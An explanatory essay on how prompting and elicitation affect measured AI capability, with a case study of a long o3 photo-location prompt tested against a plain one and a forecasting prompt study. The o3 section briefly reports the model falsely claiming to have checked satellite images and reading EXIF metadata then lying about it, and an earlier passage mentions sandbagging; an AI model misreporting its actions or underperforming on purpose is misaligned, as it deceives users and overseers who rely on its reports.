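# Structured prompting and the measurement of what AI models can do

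## What a measured capability depends on

A language model is a program that continues a given text. Companies build such models for general use, and nobody can list in advance what a new one will be good at, so developers, buyers and governments find out by testing. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and the model's score is the share it gets right. The text used to put a question to the model is called the prompt. The score depends on the prompt as well as the model, and often on a good deal of other software, though people tend to quote it as a fact about the model alone.

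A model can get the same question right or wrong depending on how it is prompted. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example, which asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt began with one solved problem that showed only its final answer, the model answered 27. When the solved problem also showed its working, the model wrote out its own working (23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9) and answered 9. A tester who used only the first prompt would have recorded that the model cannot do two-step arithmetic.

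Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a child who understands that other people can hold false beliefs but fails a test of this because she misunderstands the wording of the question. Prompt format and limits on the output can likewise make a language model fail at a task it is capable of. It is also possible to perform well without competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) contrasts a student who passes by cheating with one who has learned the material but fails from anxiety.

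*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts an account by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, on which a model has the capability to do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". The main difficulty is that someone has to decide what counts as trying for a program. It could mean being given a clearer request, more time, a calculator or a week of extra training, and conclusions about what the model can do can differ depending on that choice.

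### The terms

Elicitation is everything an evaluator does, short of building a new model, to get a model to show what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes both carefully written prompts and access to outside tools, and explains that safety testers care about elicitation because doing it poorly makes them underestimate what a model can do.

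Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, can uncover an existing ability or install a new one, and the line between the two is blurred. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes that heavy fine-tuning on the task itself may give the model capabilities it did not have before, while with too little, the tester may miss a model that is sandbagging, or scoring below what it could. There is no standard procedure for deciding how much fine-tuning is right.

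Most elicitation is much cheaper than that and consists of choosing words. A plain prompt is a short request that states the task and the answer format and nothing more:

> A desk lamp does not light. A new bulb made no difference. A phone charger works in the same socket. Is the fault in the bulb, the socket or the lamp? Answer with one word.

A structured prompt prescribes steps, such as listing observations, proposing hypotheses, weighing them and trying to disprove the leader:

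> A desk lamp does not light. A new bulb made no difference. A phone charger works in the same socket. Is the fault in the bulb, the socket or the lamp? First list the observations. Give each possible fault a probability. Take the most probable one and look for an observation that rules it out. If you find one, go to the next most probable fault. Then answer with one word.

The puzzle only illustrates the form and is far too easy to reveal differences between current models. Both prompts contain the same facts, but the structured one makes the model write a chain of thought, which is reasoning written before the answer. Developers train reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought without being asked, so newer models tend to gain less from an instruction to reason.

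The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools and memory, runs retries and manages the context, which is the text available to the model at any moment. The inference budget is the amount the model may use on a task, measured in tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), attempts, time or money. The prompt may come from a person or from a prompt optimizer, a program that searches for instructions and examples that raise a model's score on training questions.

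Any such search needs a check on a held-out set of questions that weren't used to write or choose the prompt. Suppose an evaluator tries 50 prompts on the same 100 questions, and each prompt has a true success rate of 60%. Chance typically moves a score on 100 questions by about 5 points either way. If the 50 results were independent, the best score would be near 71% by chance alone. The actual inflation is smaller because scores on the same questions are correlated, but the evaluator still needs new questions to measure how much of the best prompt's lead is real.

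### Unequal effort

All of this fits into a small piece of notation. Write S(M, e) for the score of model M under elicitation e, where e covers the prompt, the harness, the inference budget and whatever else the evaluator controls. Let e0 be a plain prompt and e1 some stronger elicitation. The elicitation gap of M is the difference between its two scores on the same tasks:

S(M, e1) − S(M, e0)

Elicitation can have a large effect on a model's measured capability. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an earlier forecasting study in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, under low elicitation and 62.2% under high elicitation.

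Now suppose that a developer publishes its own model A under strong elicitation next to a rival B under a plain prompt. The published difference splits into two parts:

S(A, e1) − S(B, e0) = [S(A, e0) − S(B, e0)] + [S(A, e1) − S(A, e0)]

The left bracket is the difference between A's and B's scores under equal plain prompts. The right bracket is A's elicitation gap, which contains no information about B. For example, if A scores 60 with a plain prompt and 70 with more effort at prompting, and B scores 65 with a plain prompt, the published table shows A ahead by 5 points. Under equal plain prompts, A is behind by 5, so its elicitation gap of 10 points reverses the order.

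The table is missing S(B, e1). If B would gain more than 5 points from the same effort, B leads under both conditions and the table is wrong about which model is better. If B would gain only 3, B leads with plain prompts and A leads with strong ones, 70 to 68. In that case there is no single true order, and a buyer should look at the condition closest to their own use. "The same effort" is also harder to define than the formula suggests, since a prompt tuned on A may suit B badly. An evaluator can give both models the same wording, the same hours of tuning, or the same inference budget, and these choices can give different results.

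Readers often can't tell how a model was tested. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited thousands of papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Of the full-text articles on reasoning models, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. They argue that a capability claim that omits the elicitation is a claim about one testing configuration, yet they estimate that about half of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general. The audit did not rerun any tests, so it cannot show that fuller elicitation would have changed a given result.

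### Why a success counts for more than a failure

In 2020 OpenAI gave outside users access to its model GPT-3, and many of them posted examples of things it could not do. The essayist Gwern found that he could often repair these failures by rewriting the prompt. He concluded that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence", where sampling means drawing outputs from the model. The sentence had appeared by 18 July 2020, when a user quoted it in *The GPT-3 in Your MFA*, a thread on the forum MetaFilter. Gwern compares sampling to an IQ test, which a child can easily fail on purpose but is unlikely to ace by accident.

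GPT-3 scored below chance on a benchmark called Word in Context in OpenAI's own paper, but Gwern reports that better prompting brought it above 70%. Wei and colleagues also found that success depended on the prompt. Two co-authors tried their best to write a prompt that would get a model to reverse a list of five items and could not, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

The asymmetry follows from the notation. Let the capability of M be its highest score over all the elicitations that an evaluator is willing to allow:

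C(M) = max S(M, e), over all allowed e

Every true score S(M, e) is then a lower bound on C(M). Only a score higher than the earlier ones raises this bound, and a low score gives little evidence about prompts that nobody tried. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, treats its measurements as lower bounds that depend on elicitation, even after two to three engineer-weeks of tuning the harness for two of its models.

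A success is evidence of a capability only if it comes from neither luck nor leakage. Luck is easy to underestimate on multiple-choice tests. Wei and colleagues found that Google's PaLM 540B scored 25.2% with standard prompting on AQuA, a set of algebra questions with five options each. Random guessing would average 20%, so a correct answer at that level is very little evidence that the model can solve the problem. Leakage means that the model got the answer without solving the problem, because the answer was in its training data or someone included it in the prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, found that a significant minority of one benchmark appeared to be in the model's training data, though their analysis suggested a negligible effect on the score.

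Researchers have not applied the rule evenly. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* observes that they often question whether a language model's good performance shows competence, but seldom question whether bad performance shows a lack of it. Past evidence gives some reason to doubt both inferences. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of methods for drawing out hidden abilities, cites many cases in which people got new capabilities out of a model, sometimes long after its release.

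Taken to its limit, though, Gwern's rule would make it impossible to conclude that a model can't do something, since there is always another prompt. Ten failures under varied prompts, with tools and a generous budget, are still much stronger evidence of inability than one failure under a plain prompt. *STaD* (2026) turns this into a scale by adding help to a task in steps and recording k, the smallest amount of help with which the model succeeds. A task has k = 0 if the model solves it alone, a positive k if it needs help, and k = −1 if it fails even with all the help on offer. A score of −1 doesn't prove inability, but it is much better evidence than failure without help.

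### Where prompting came from

Before GPT-3, getting a language model to do a new task usually meant fine-tuning it on thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues put the examples in the prompt instead and left the model unchanged. They called the method few-shot when the prompt held several worked examples (typically 10 to 100), one-shot when it held one, and zero-shot when it held only an instruction. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot and 86.4% few-shot.

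These examples gave only a question and an answer. In 2022, Wei and colleagues added the intermediate reasoning steps and called this chain-of-thought prompting. With eight such examples, PaLM 540B's score rose from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. Small models did not improve; they wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and often scored lower than before.

The examples turned out to be unnecessary. Later that year, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" and let it continue. The score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on the arithmetic set MultiArith. On CommonsenseQA, which asks everyday multiple-choice questions, the same sentence lowered its score from 68.8% to 64.6%, so an elicitation gap can be negative. None of these models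 was a reasoning model in today's sense, and the size of the gains is specific to models of that period.

### Four ways a structured prompt could help

A structured prompt may help only by specifying the task, as seems to have happened with LAMBADA. The right answer is always a single word, but a prompt without examples doesn't indicate this, so the model spreads its probability over longer continuations that would also make sense. Several fill-in-the-blank examples showed GPT-3 the format, but one was not enough, and the one-shot score (72.5%) was lower than the zero-shot score. In such cases, a better-worded plain prompt should capture most of the gain.

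A long prompt can also include facts, definitions or rules of thumb that the model lacks or would not have used, and some of the credit for a higher score then belongs to the person who wrote the prompt. If the added information explains the gain, a bare list of the same facts should work about as well as the full procedure. Added information cannot explain the result that Kojima and colleagues got on MultiArith, because their sentence contains no fact about any problem. Even the single word "First," raised the score to 77.3%.

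A measured capability also depends on computation. A model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes, so it does more calculation when it writes a longer text before the answer. More attempts have a similar effect. Kojima and colleagues report that PaLM 540B rose from 43.0% to 70.1% on GSM8K when the final answer was the majority vote over many chains of thought. If computation fully explains the gains from structured prompting, a plain prompt with an equal inference budget should score as well. Wei and colleagues tested a crude version of this idea by having the model print a row of dots before its answer. On GSM8K, Google's LaMDA 137B scored 6.4% with the dots, 6.5% with standard prompting and 14.3% with a chain of thought. The row was only as long as the equation needed to solve the problem, which is shorter than most written reasoning, so the test doesn't show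 what a longer row would do.

The remaining possibility is that the prompt changes the order of reasoning. A model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the answer cannot change it. When Wei and colleagues moved the reasoning after the answer, LaMDA's score fell back to 6.1%. Together with the result for the dots, this suggests that the content of the steps matters and must come before the answer. A prompt that asks for rival hypotheses and an attempt at disproof before the verdict relies on such steps improving the answer. They can also make it worse. Kojima and colleagues saw text-davinci-002 reach the correct result, continue with unnecessary steps and change its answer to a wrong one.

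A long structured prompt usually does several of these things at once, and comparing it with a plain prompt measures only their combined effect. To separate the effects, the evaluator needs extra runs that supply the prompt's facts without its steps, give the plain prompt the same inference budget, or ask for the steps after the answer.

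## The long photo-location prompt for o3

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model that accepts images as well as text. About two weeks later the journalist Kelsey Piper gave it a nondescript photo of a beach, and it correctly named Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. People practise the same skill in GeoGuessr, an online game in which players see a Google Street View scene and mark its position on a map. Piper had a structured photo-location prompt of roughly a thousand words, which she said markedly improved o3's results. According to Sean Goedecke's *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, she built it by asking o3, whenever it got a photo wrong, how it could have avoided the mistake, and then adding the answer to the prompt.

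### The steps and the errors they target

The blogger Scott Alexander printed the whole prompt in Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*. It opens with a list of o3's supposed habits. The model usually gets the continent and country right, but it settles too early on one place within a region. In the prompt's example, o3 rules out London and stays with Buffalo, New York, when it should have looked at other places near Buffalo. The model also tends to claim that it has checked satellite images when it has not opened any.

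The protocol starts with a rule against metadata. Cameras and phones often store coordinates in the image file as EXIF data, and ChatGPT may have access to its user's approximate location. The model must work only from the picture and permitted web searches, and report any accidental use of other hints. This precaution was reasonable, since the programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* that he had to switch off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations to keep it from using them. He also passes on a report that o3 once read a photo's EXIF data with code and then lied about it.

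The model next lists its raw observations in at most ten bullet points. It may include only what it can see or measure, and must avoid adjectives that already contain an interpretation. This is meant to keep it from deciding on a place first and then describing the picture to fit. The prompt names many details to look for, such as street-lights, the length of sidewalk squares, power lines, fences and slopes. The model should list every region where each detail occurs, since naming only the most typical region is another way to narrow the search too early.

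The model then reasons separately about five categories of clue, in no more than two sentences each: climate and vegetation, landforms, buildings, culture and infrastructure, and light and shadow. Keeping them apart presumably stops one striking clue from influencing how the model interprets the rest. Because people grow roses and lawns in many climates, the model should also distinguish planted vegetation from wild vegetation, and ask whether the wild plants would look out of place in each candidate region.

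After that, the model must produce a table of exactly five candidates, each with its supporting clues and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. The first and fifth must be at least 160 km apart. This rule is meant to prevent a shortlist of five neighbouring towns, but it is weak because the first four can still be neighbours. The ratings are not probabilities and need not be consistent with each other.

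The model also turns each clue into a search phrase that doesn't name a region. A search for "California beach dunes" will return Californian beaches, whatever the photo shows. A neutral phrase may bring up a region missing from the shortlist.

The model chooses a leading guess only at this point, along with one alternative that it is willing to test equally hard. It must state in advance what would refute the leading guess ("If I see X, this guess dies") and look for things that should be in the picture but aren't. It then stops and asks the user for permission to search. A line in capitals reminds it that it has not looked at any images yet, a response to the imaginary satellite checks.

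For each surviving candidate, the verification plan lists what to check and the exact phrase to search for. The prompt tells the model that the last step, choosing the final location, is "where you usually fail". The model must check whether it narrowed down too soon, name nearby places with the same cues and look for evidence in their favour. It must then compare them with the leading candidate without favouring either. Finally, it gives a location and an error radius, which it should widen if the clues are weak.

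An appendix explains how to calculate latitude from a shadow. If an object of height H casts a shadow of length S, the sun's elevation is θ = arctan(H / S), and the latitude is about 90° − θ plus the solar declination, an angle that depends on the date. The prompt tells the model to allow an error of half a degree to one degree, but doesn't mention that the formula holds only at solar noon (and, in this form, only when the sun is to the south). At latitude 30° on the equinox, the sun is 60° high at noon and about 38° high three hours later. Using the later elevation gives a latitude of 52°, roughly 2,500 km too far north. Long prompts can contain errors like this, and nobody had checked this one line by line.

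### Alexander's pictures

Alexander ran the prompt on five pictures and a bonus. The first came from Google Street View, and the others were his own old photos, which he had never put online. He removed the metadata by taking screenshots and saving them again, and he flipped the pictures horizontally to make them harder to match with Street View.

| Picture | True location | o3's answer |
|---|---|---|
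| Flat, empty plain | Near Amistad, on the Texas–New Mexico border | Llano Estacado, the right region; when pressed, a point about 110 miles away |
| Rocks and a home-made flag | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, ±8 km |
| College dorm room | Sonoma State University, California | A large public university, with Ohio State as an example |
| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest, then England, then Wisconsin |
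| Close-up of brown river water | The Mekong at Chiang Saen, Thailand | The Ganges near Varanasi; the Mekong came fourth |
| The house with that lawn | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

Alexander counted the first two as successes, and the Nepal guess astonished him. Some of the misses were partly right. o3 dated the dorm room photo to about 2000–2007, and Alexander took it around 2005. When he told o3 that the river photo was from 2008, it moved the Mekong to first place, though it chose a stretch near Phnom Penh in Cambodia. The house is the most surprising failure. Its photo had far more clues than the one of the empty plain, but o3 gave Michigan and Ontario together only about 10%.

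He concluded that o3 really was that good, and his pictures are decent evidence of the model's ability. They don't show whether the prompt helped, because he didn't run the same pictures with a plain prompt. In the notation of the previous section, he measured S(o3, e1) but not S(o3, e0), so the elicitation gap could have been large, zero or negative.

Readers then tried the prompt on their own photos. The most thorough set in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* came from a commenter called Disordered Fermion, who tested it on ten. o3 placed four of them within about 3 km, two of those after a follow-up question, but it mistook central Illinois for Japan, 10,500 km away, and Buffalo for South Wales. The median error was about 255 km. Fermion noticed that the hits were mostly tourist destinations, and Alexander found this the most useful rule of thumb for predicting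 o3's successes. *Vision-Language Reasoning for Geolocalization* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a different model, whose correctly located photos clustered around big population centres and famous landmarks. Because the choice of photos can change the result a great deal, trials on different photos can't be used to compare prompts.

### What o3 did with a short request

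There was already some evidence that o3 didn't need the protocol. Willison gave it a photo from a bar near his home in El Granada, California, with the request "Guess where this photo was taken". The model spent almost seven minutes on the task, cropping and enlarging parts of the photo about 25 times and comparing what it found with earlier observations. Its answer included a table of clues. The first guess was Cambria, about 200 miles away, and the alternative was the stretch of coast that includes El Granada.

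That already includes much of Piper's protocol, with observations, clues sorted by type, a leading guess and an alternative. Willison later realised that o3 had been told roughly where he was, so the El Granada result is suspect. He repeated the test using photos from Madagascar and Buenos Aires, stripped of EXIF data, and found the answers convincing.

Sam Patterson, a GeoGuessr player just below the top division, played five rounds against o3. Willison reports in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* that o3's guess was closer in only two rounds, but it won narrowly on points. Alexander doubted that this showed o3's full strength, partly because Patterson had not used Piper's prompt, although the only evidence for the prompt at that point was Piper's impression that it helped.

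Romero (2025) went further in *OpenAI o3's GeoGuessr Skills Reveal Something Deeply Unsettling About AI*. He wrote that o3 did not play nearly as well without the right prompt, and he presented the episode as a striking case of Gwern's rule that sampling can't prove the absence of knowledge, though he asked readers to tell him if he was giving a complex prompt too much credit. The rule is sound, and nobody noticed o3's ability for two weeks, but people may have missed it simply because they hadn't asked o3 to locate photos.

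### A test on 200 photographs

Goedecke ran the missing comparison in May 2026. He collected 200 photos from Wikimedia Commons, iNaturalist and Geograph Britain and Ireland. Most showed roads and landscapes, and twelve showed indoor scenes. He checked that the files contained no EXIF data, then gave each photo to o3 twice, once with a plain prompt and once with Piper's.

| | Plain prompt | Long prompt |
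|---|---|---|
| Median error | 83.2 km | 102.3 km |
| Mean error | 440.7 km | 481.9 km |
| Within 25 km | 58 | 59 |
| Within 100 km | 109 | 99 |
| Within 500 km | 176 | 172 |
| Within 1,000 km | 182 | 180 |

The plain prompt did better on every row except one, where it was behind by one photo. Goedecke says o3 consistently guessed closer to the true location with the plain prompt. That slightly overstates the result, because differences of this size can easily come from chance.

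Take the 100 km threshold, where the gap is largest. The plain prompt succeeded on 54.5% of the photos and the long one on 49.5%, so the estimated effect of the long prompt is −5 percentage points. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.545 × 0.455 / 200 + 0.495 × 0.505 / 200) ≈ 0.050

and a 95% interval is −5 ± 1.96 × 5.0, or about −15 to +5 points. The long prompt may have done considerable harm, no harm, or a little good. The test gives no sign of a benefit and makes a large one unlikely. It doesn't show harm, though structured prompts can do some, as one that made models propose and evaluate answers did in forecasting.

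The medians are no more decisive. With 200 photos, a 95% interval for the median runs from about the 86th closest guess to the 115th. Only 109 of the plain prompt's guesses were within 100 km, so the interval for its median of 83.2 km extends past 100 km.

The samples weren't independent, because both prompts were tested on the same photos. Some photos are easy under any prompt and others are hopeless. A paired analysis would remove that shared variation, but it needs a count of the photos on which exactly one prompt came within 100 km. Suppose there were 60 such photos, with the plain prompt succeeding on 35 and the long one on 25. The interval would shrink to about −13 to +3. With the same 10-photo gap but 26 or fewer such photos, the interval would lie entirely below zero, and the test would be evidence that the long prompt did harm. The totals in Goedecke's table don't show how many such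 photos there were.

The 25 km row deserves more attention than Goedecke gives it. According to the prompt, o3 already gets the country right but struggles to find the exact place within a region. A successful protocol should therefore help most at short distances. There was plenty of room for improvement, since o3 failed to place 142 photos within 25 km with the plain prompt. With the long prompt, that number fell by one. The interval for the difference is about −8 to +9 points, so a moderate benefit at this distance is still possible, but nothing in the data suggests one.

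With the long prompt, o3 thought only about one second longer on average, although its longest run took ten minutes, compared with five without it. This comparison is cleaner than most because the two conditions had nearly the same amount of reasoning, so a large difference in computation can't be masking an effect of the steps.

### How far the test reaches

Commenters on the forum Hacker News objected that the photos were public and o3 might have seen them in training. Goedecke answers that the models would then have done better, and that the comparison between prompts is useful either way. The first answer rules out wholesale memorisation, but o3 could have remembered a few dozen photos. The second is mostly right, since both prompts had the same advantage, but remembered photos would shrink any real difference between the prompts. If o3 recognised 30% of the photos under either prompt,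 a 10-point gain on the rest would be only a 7-point gain overall.

He also ran each prompt only once per photo, and o3 can give different answers to the same question. The interval above already covers this variation, as well as variation from the choice of photos, because it was calculated by treating each answer as a random draw. More runs would still narrow the interval and show on which photos the long prompt consistently helps or hurts.

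A more serious objection is that the test may have left out half the protocol. Piper's prompt includes a web search stage, before which the model must stop and wait for the user's go-ahead. Goedecke's post doesn't specify whether o3 could search, whether it received a go-ahead, or whether it had a tool for cropping and enlarging the picture. o3 thought for only one second longer with the long prompt than with the plain one, which suggests that the long prompt didn't lead it to do many more searches.

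Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities*, gave several models extra tools and found that distance error fell by up to 30.6%. In Patterson's account, in Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, search was probably important in a round set in Austria, because o3 mentioned a website that named the town, but o3 was still very capable in rounds without search. A prompt that organises searches well could therefore help when search is on. To test this, an evaluator would have to run both prompts with the same search tool and send the go-ahead automatically.

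The prompt may also work on Piper's kind of photo and not on others, a limit that a held-out set is supposed to reveal. Its advice is full of North American detail, such as contractor stamps in sidewalks, chaparral shrubs and the property sites Redfin and Zillow, while one of Goedecke's three sources covers only Britain and Ireland. A test on new photos of American suburbs would be fairer to Piper, but admirers of the prompt had recommended it for photos in general.

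Daniel Kang, a commenter on Alexander's blog, suggested that OpenAI had probably trained o3 on tasks like GeoGuessr, because the answers are easy to check automatically. If so, o3 had already learned its own procedure through trial and error, which might explain why a sensible prompt would add nothing. Alexander found this plausible but noted some evidence against it. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are not reasoning models, scored almost as well as the reasoning models on a benchmark called DeepGuessr.

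Goedecke used his photos for one more question, whether two later OpenAI models had kept o3's skill. He gave them the plain prompt only.

| Model, plain prompt | Median error | Within 25 km | Within 100 km | Within 500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 83.2 km | 58 | 109 | 176 |
| GPT-5.4 | 163.3 km | 26 | 74 | 148 |
| GPT-5.5 | 156.5 km | 39 | 77 | 161 |

At 100 km, o3 leads GPT-5.5 by 16 points, with an interval of about 6 to 26 calculated in the same way. Unlike the difference between the prompts, this one is too large to attribute to chance. Goedecke concludes that whatever made o3 good at the task hasn't transferred to newer models, but his data support only the narrower claim that the newer models did worse when he asked them plainly. He didn't try a higher reasoning setting or an image tool, either of which might have closed some of the gap.

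Independent tests offer him some support. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes a comparison by the investigative group Bellingcat, in which o4-mini-high, a smaller OpenAI model than o3, was the clear winner in June 2025. When Bellingcat repeated the test two months later, it also gave five of the hardest images to the expensive GPT-5 Pro, which, GIJN reports, did no better than o4-mini-high. However, *GeoGuessBench*, an unsigned leaderboard of 15 models, ranks o3 third, just behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

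### Getting a model to attempt the task

A prompt can also raise a score by getting the model to attempt a task it would otherwise skip. Some small trials on an internet forum in spring 2025 show this with o3. One user sent it five landscape photos, each in a new conversation with only the words "This picture was taken". In three of the five, o3 tried to work out the location. In another it described the weather, and in the remaining one it mainly read the date from the file name.

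Another user repeated the trial on the same photos and also got three location guesses out of five, compared with none for "Here is a picture". This is weak evidence, but the first user then did 175 runs on o4-mini, using seven vague prompts and five photos, with five attempts at each combination. "This picture was taken" produced the most location guesses, and "Here is a picture" tied for the fewest.

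The probable reason is that "This picture was taken" is an unfinished sentence, and such sentences usually continue with a place or a date. It contains no advice about locating anything. To keep the two effects apart, write a(e) for the share of photos on which the model attempts a location under prompt e, and p(e) for the share of those attempts that are right. Its overall success rate is

a(e) × p(e)

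Suppose that when the message is vague, the model guesses a location for 60% of photos and half of its guesses are right, for a success rate of 30%. If a clear request makes it guess every time and half the guesses are still right, the rate rises to 50%, though the model is no better at reading landscapes. Both of Goedecke's prompts asked for a location, so his comparison almost entirely measures the accuracy of the guesses. Someone who first sends a photo with no question, gets a description of the scene, and then pastes in a thousand words about GeoGuessr will see a large improvement, but a single line asking for the location might have produced all of it.

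### Advice from the model about itself

Piper built the prompt by asking o3 why it had missed a location and writing down the answer for next time. A language model's answer to that question is much weaker evidence than it seems, though the method looks sensible because it is a natural way to help a student. When a user asks o3 why it made a mistake, it writes new text that fits the conversation so far, including the correct answer the user has just supplied. That text may plausibly explain how somebody could make such a mistake without describing the computation that led to this one.

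Such accounts are easy to write in hindsight. When Alexander told o3 where his house really was, it replied that it should have known. Before it had the answer, o3 had given the Minneapolis area a probability of about 70% based on the same picture. *GeoRC* (2026), a benchmark that compares models' explanations with those of expert players, found that models rival the experts at locating photos but are poor at explaining which evidence led to a guess, even when the guess is right. There is therefore little reason to trust their explanations of wrong guesses.

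Goedecke adds that models will almost always agree that a change to the prompt helped. The user's own experience can seem to confirm this. Suppose o3 gets half of all photos right whatever the prompt. After each miss the user adds a line, and half the time o3 gets the next photo right, so the line seems to have helped even though it did nothing. Nobody retests the photos o3 used to get right to see if it still does.

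Some of the wording suggests that the model's advice went into the prompt with little editing. The prompt addresses o3 as "you" except in the passage on slopes, which says "force myself to look for them". It also asks for a ten-second zoom on every street-light and for a ruler on the screen, which are instructions for a person at a desk.

A model's suggestions are still useful as hypotheses about what might help. They are easy to get, and some will be right. An evaluator can find out which by running the prompt with and without each suggestion on held-out photos. Goedecke's benchmark took him about six hours and cost about $15, and he estimates that even 40 images would have cast doubt on the prompt. He admits that the work was harder in 2025, when o3 cost about five times as much and coding agents were worse, and that he hadn't bothered to do it then either.

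### Other tests of location prompts

*Image-based Geo-localization for Robotics* (2025), an earlier comparison, found the opposite with older vision models. It tested single-sentence prompts against a longer "least-to-most" prompt, which works up from easier sub-questions to the full problem. The single-sentence prompts consistently did worse on a standard set of photos, and none of their wordings was reliable across the models. Some models, LLaVA-13b in particular, occasionally copied coordinates from the prompt as their answer, and the researchers excluded those cases when they measured consistency. None of these models had been trained to reason at length, so the longer prompt could help them more than it could help o3.

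Wu and colleagues built the structure into a model's training instead of its prompt. They converted the coordinates of 500,000 photos into chains of country, region and city, and trained the model to go through these levels before giving coordinates. They then refined it with a reward for guesses close to the true position. The model placed 41.5% of a standard set of 3,000 photos within 25 km of their true position, slightly ahead of the best earlier method that didn't look up similar images (40.2%). This suggests that working from large areas to small ones can be a good way to locate a photo. It doesn't show that asking for this order would help a model that already has its own method, because Wu and colleagues' training also taught their model geography.

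The closest later test to Goedecke's is *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), which studied five models on street photos from 109 sites in 30 cities. Zhang and Wang added a hint such as "I took this photo near X", which was true but could be off by up to 6 km. When a photo contained few clues to its location, the models tended just to repeat the hint. To counter this, Zhang and Wang tried a short warning that the user might be mistaken and that the model should rely mainly on what it saw. They also tried a structured checklist of evidence, which they judged by criteria they had fixed in advance.

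The checklist didn't help, whether or not the picture contained enough clues to locate the place. The models followed the short warning in both cases, but it improved their answers only when those clues were present. Without them, a model that ignored the hint had nothing better to use.

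## Thirty-eight prompts for forecasting

Forecasting suits the study of structured prompts because the answer is a probability. When a model gives an event a 70% chance, an evaluator can score that number once the outcome is known. Piper's photo prompt made o3 rate its candidate locations from 1 to 5, but nobody scored the ratings. Memorisation was a worry with Goedecke's public photos, but a model can't have memorised an outcome that came after its training data ended.

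Human forecasters also have methods that are easy to turn into prompts for a model. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers study superforecasters, the people who do best at predicting world events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Researchers recommend, among other methods, starting from the base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and then adjusting for the details of the case.

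### The Brier score

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score. It is the average of (f − o)² over all questions, where f is the forecast and o is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose the event has a true chance p. With probability p it happens and the forecast scores (1 − f)². Otherwise the forecast scores f². The expected score is therefore

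p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is the penalty for missing the true probability. If p = 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.24 and a forecast of 0.8 has one of 0.28. The overconfident forecast worsens the average score by 0.04, even though it favors the more likely outcome. On a single question, the 0.8 forecast will still score better 60% of the time, so comparing two prompts takes many questions.

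### One control and 37 variations

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers, used this score to compare 37 prompts with a plain control prompt in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025). The control asked for a probability between 0% and 100% in a fixed format. Each of the others made a small change to it, taken from research on language models, forecasting or human judgement. One of the odder prompts offered the model a tip of up to $100, but its wording rewarded extreme answers whether or not they were right.

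The team gave all 38 prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, none of them a reasoning model. The 100 yes-or-no questions came from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. All of them resolved in December 2024, after every model's training data ended. They included whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of the year, and whether the airport at Clermont-Ferrand would be warmer on 15 December than a week earlier.

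The researchers preregistered the study, which means that they filed their procedure and analysis plan in advance. For each forecast, they subtracted the control's Brier score for the same model and question. They then estimated each prompt's average effect with a statistical model that allows for differences between questions and between models. These are the most informative results:

| Prompt | What it asks for | Change in Brier score | Average distance from 50% |
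|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A probability | – | 13.4 points |
| Frequency | "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" | −0.014 | 15.2 points |
| Base rate first | "what is the historical frequency of similar events?" | −0.011 | 15.9 points |
| Chain of thought | Step-by-step reasoning before the forecast | −0.011 | 17.2 points |
| Bayesian reasoning | "For each new piece of information, produce an updated posterior estimate" | +0.030 | 19.9 points |
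| Propose-evaluate-select | "Generate 5 candidate answers to the question, providing reasoning for each" | +0.033 | 17.5 points |

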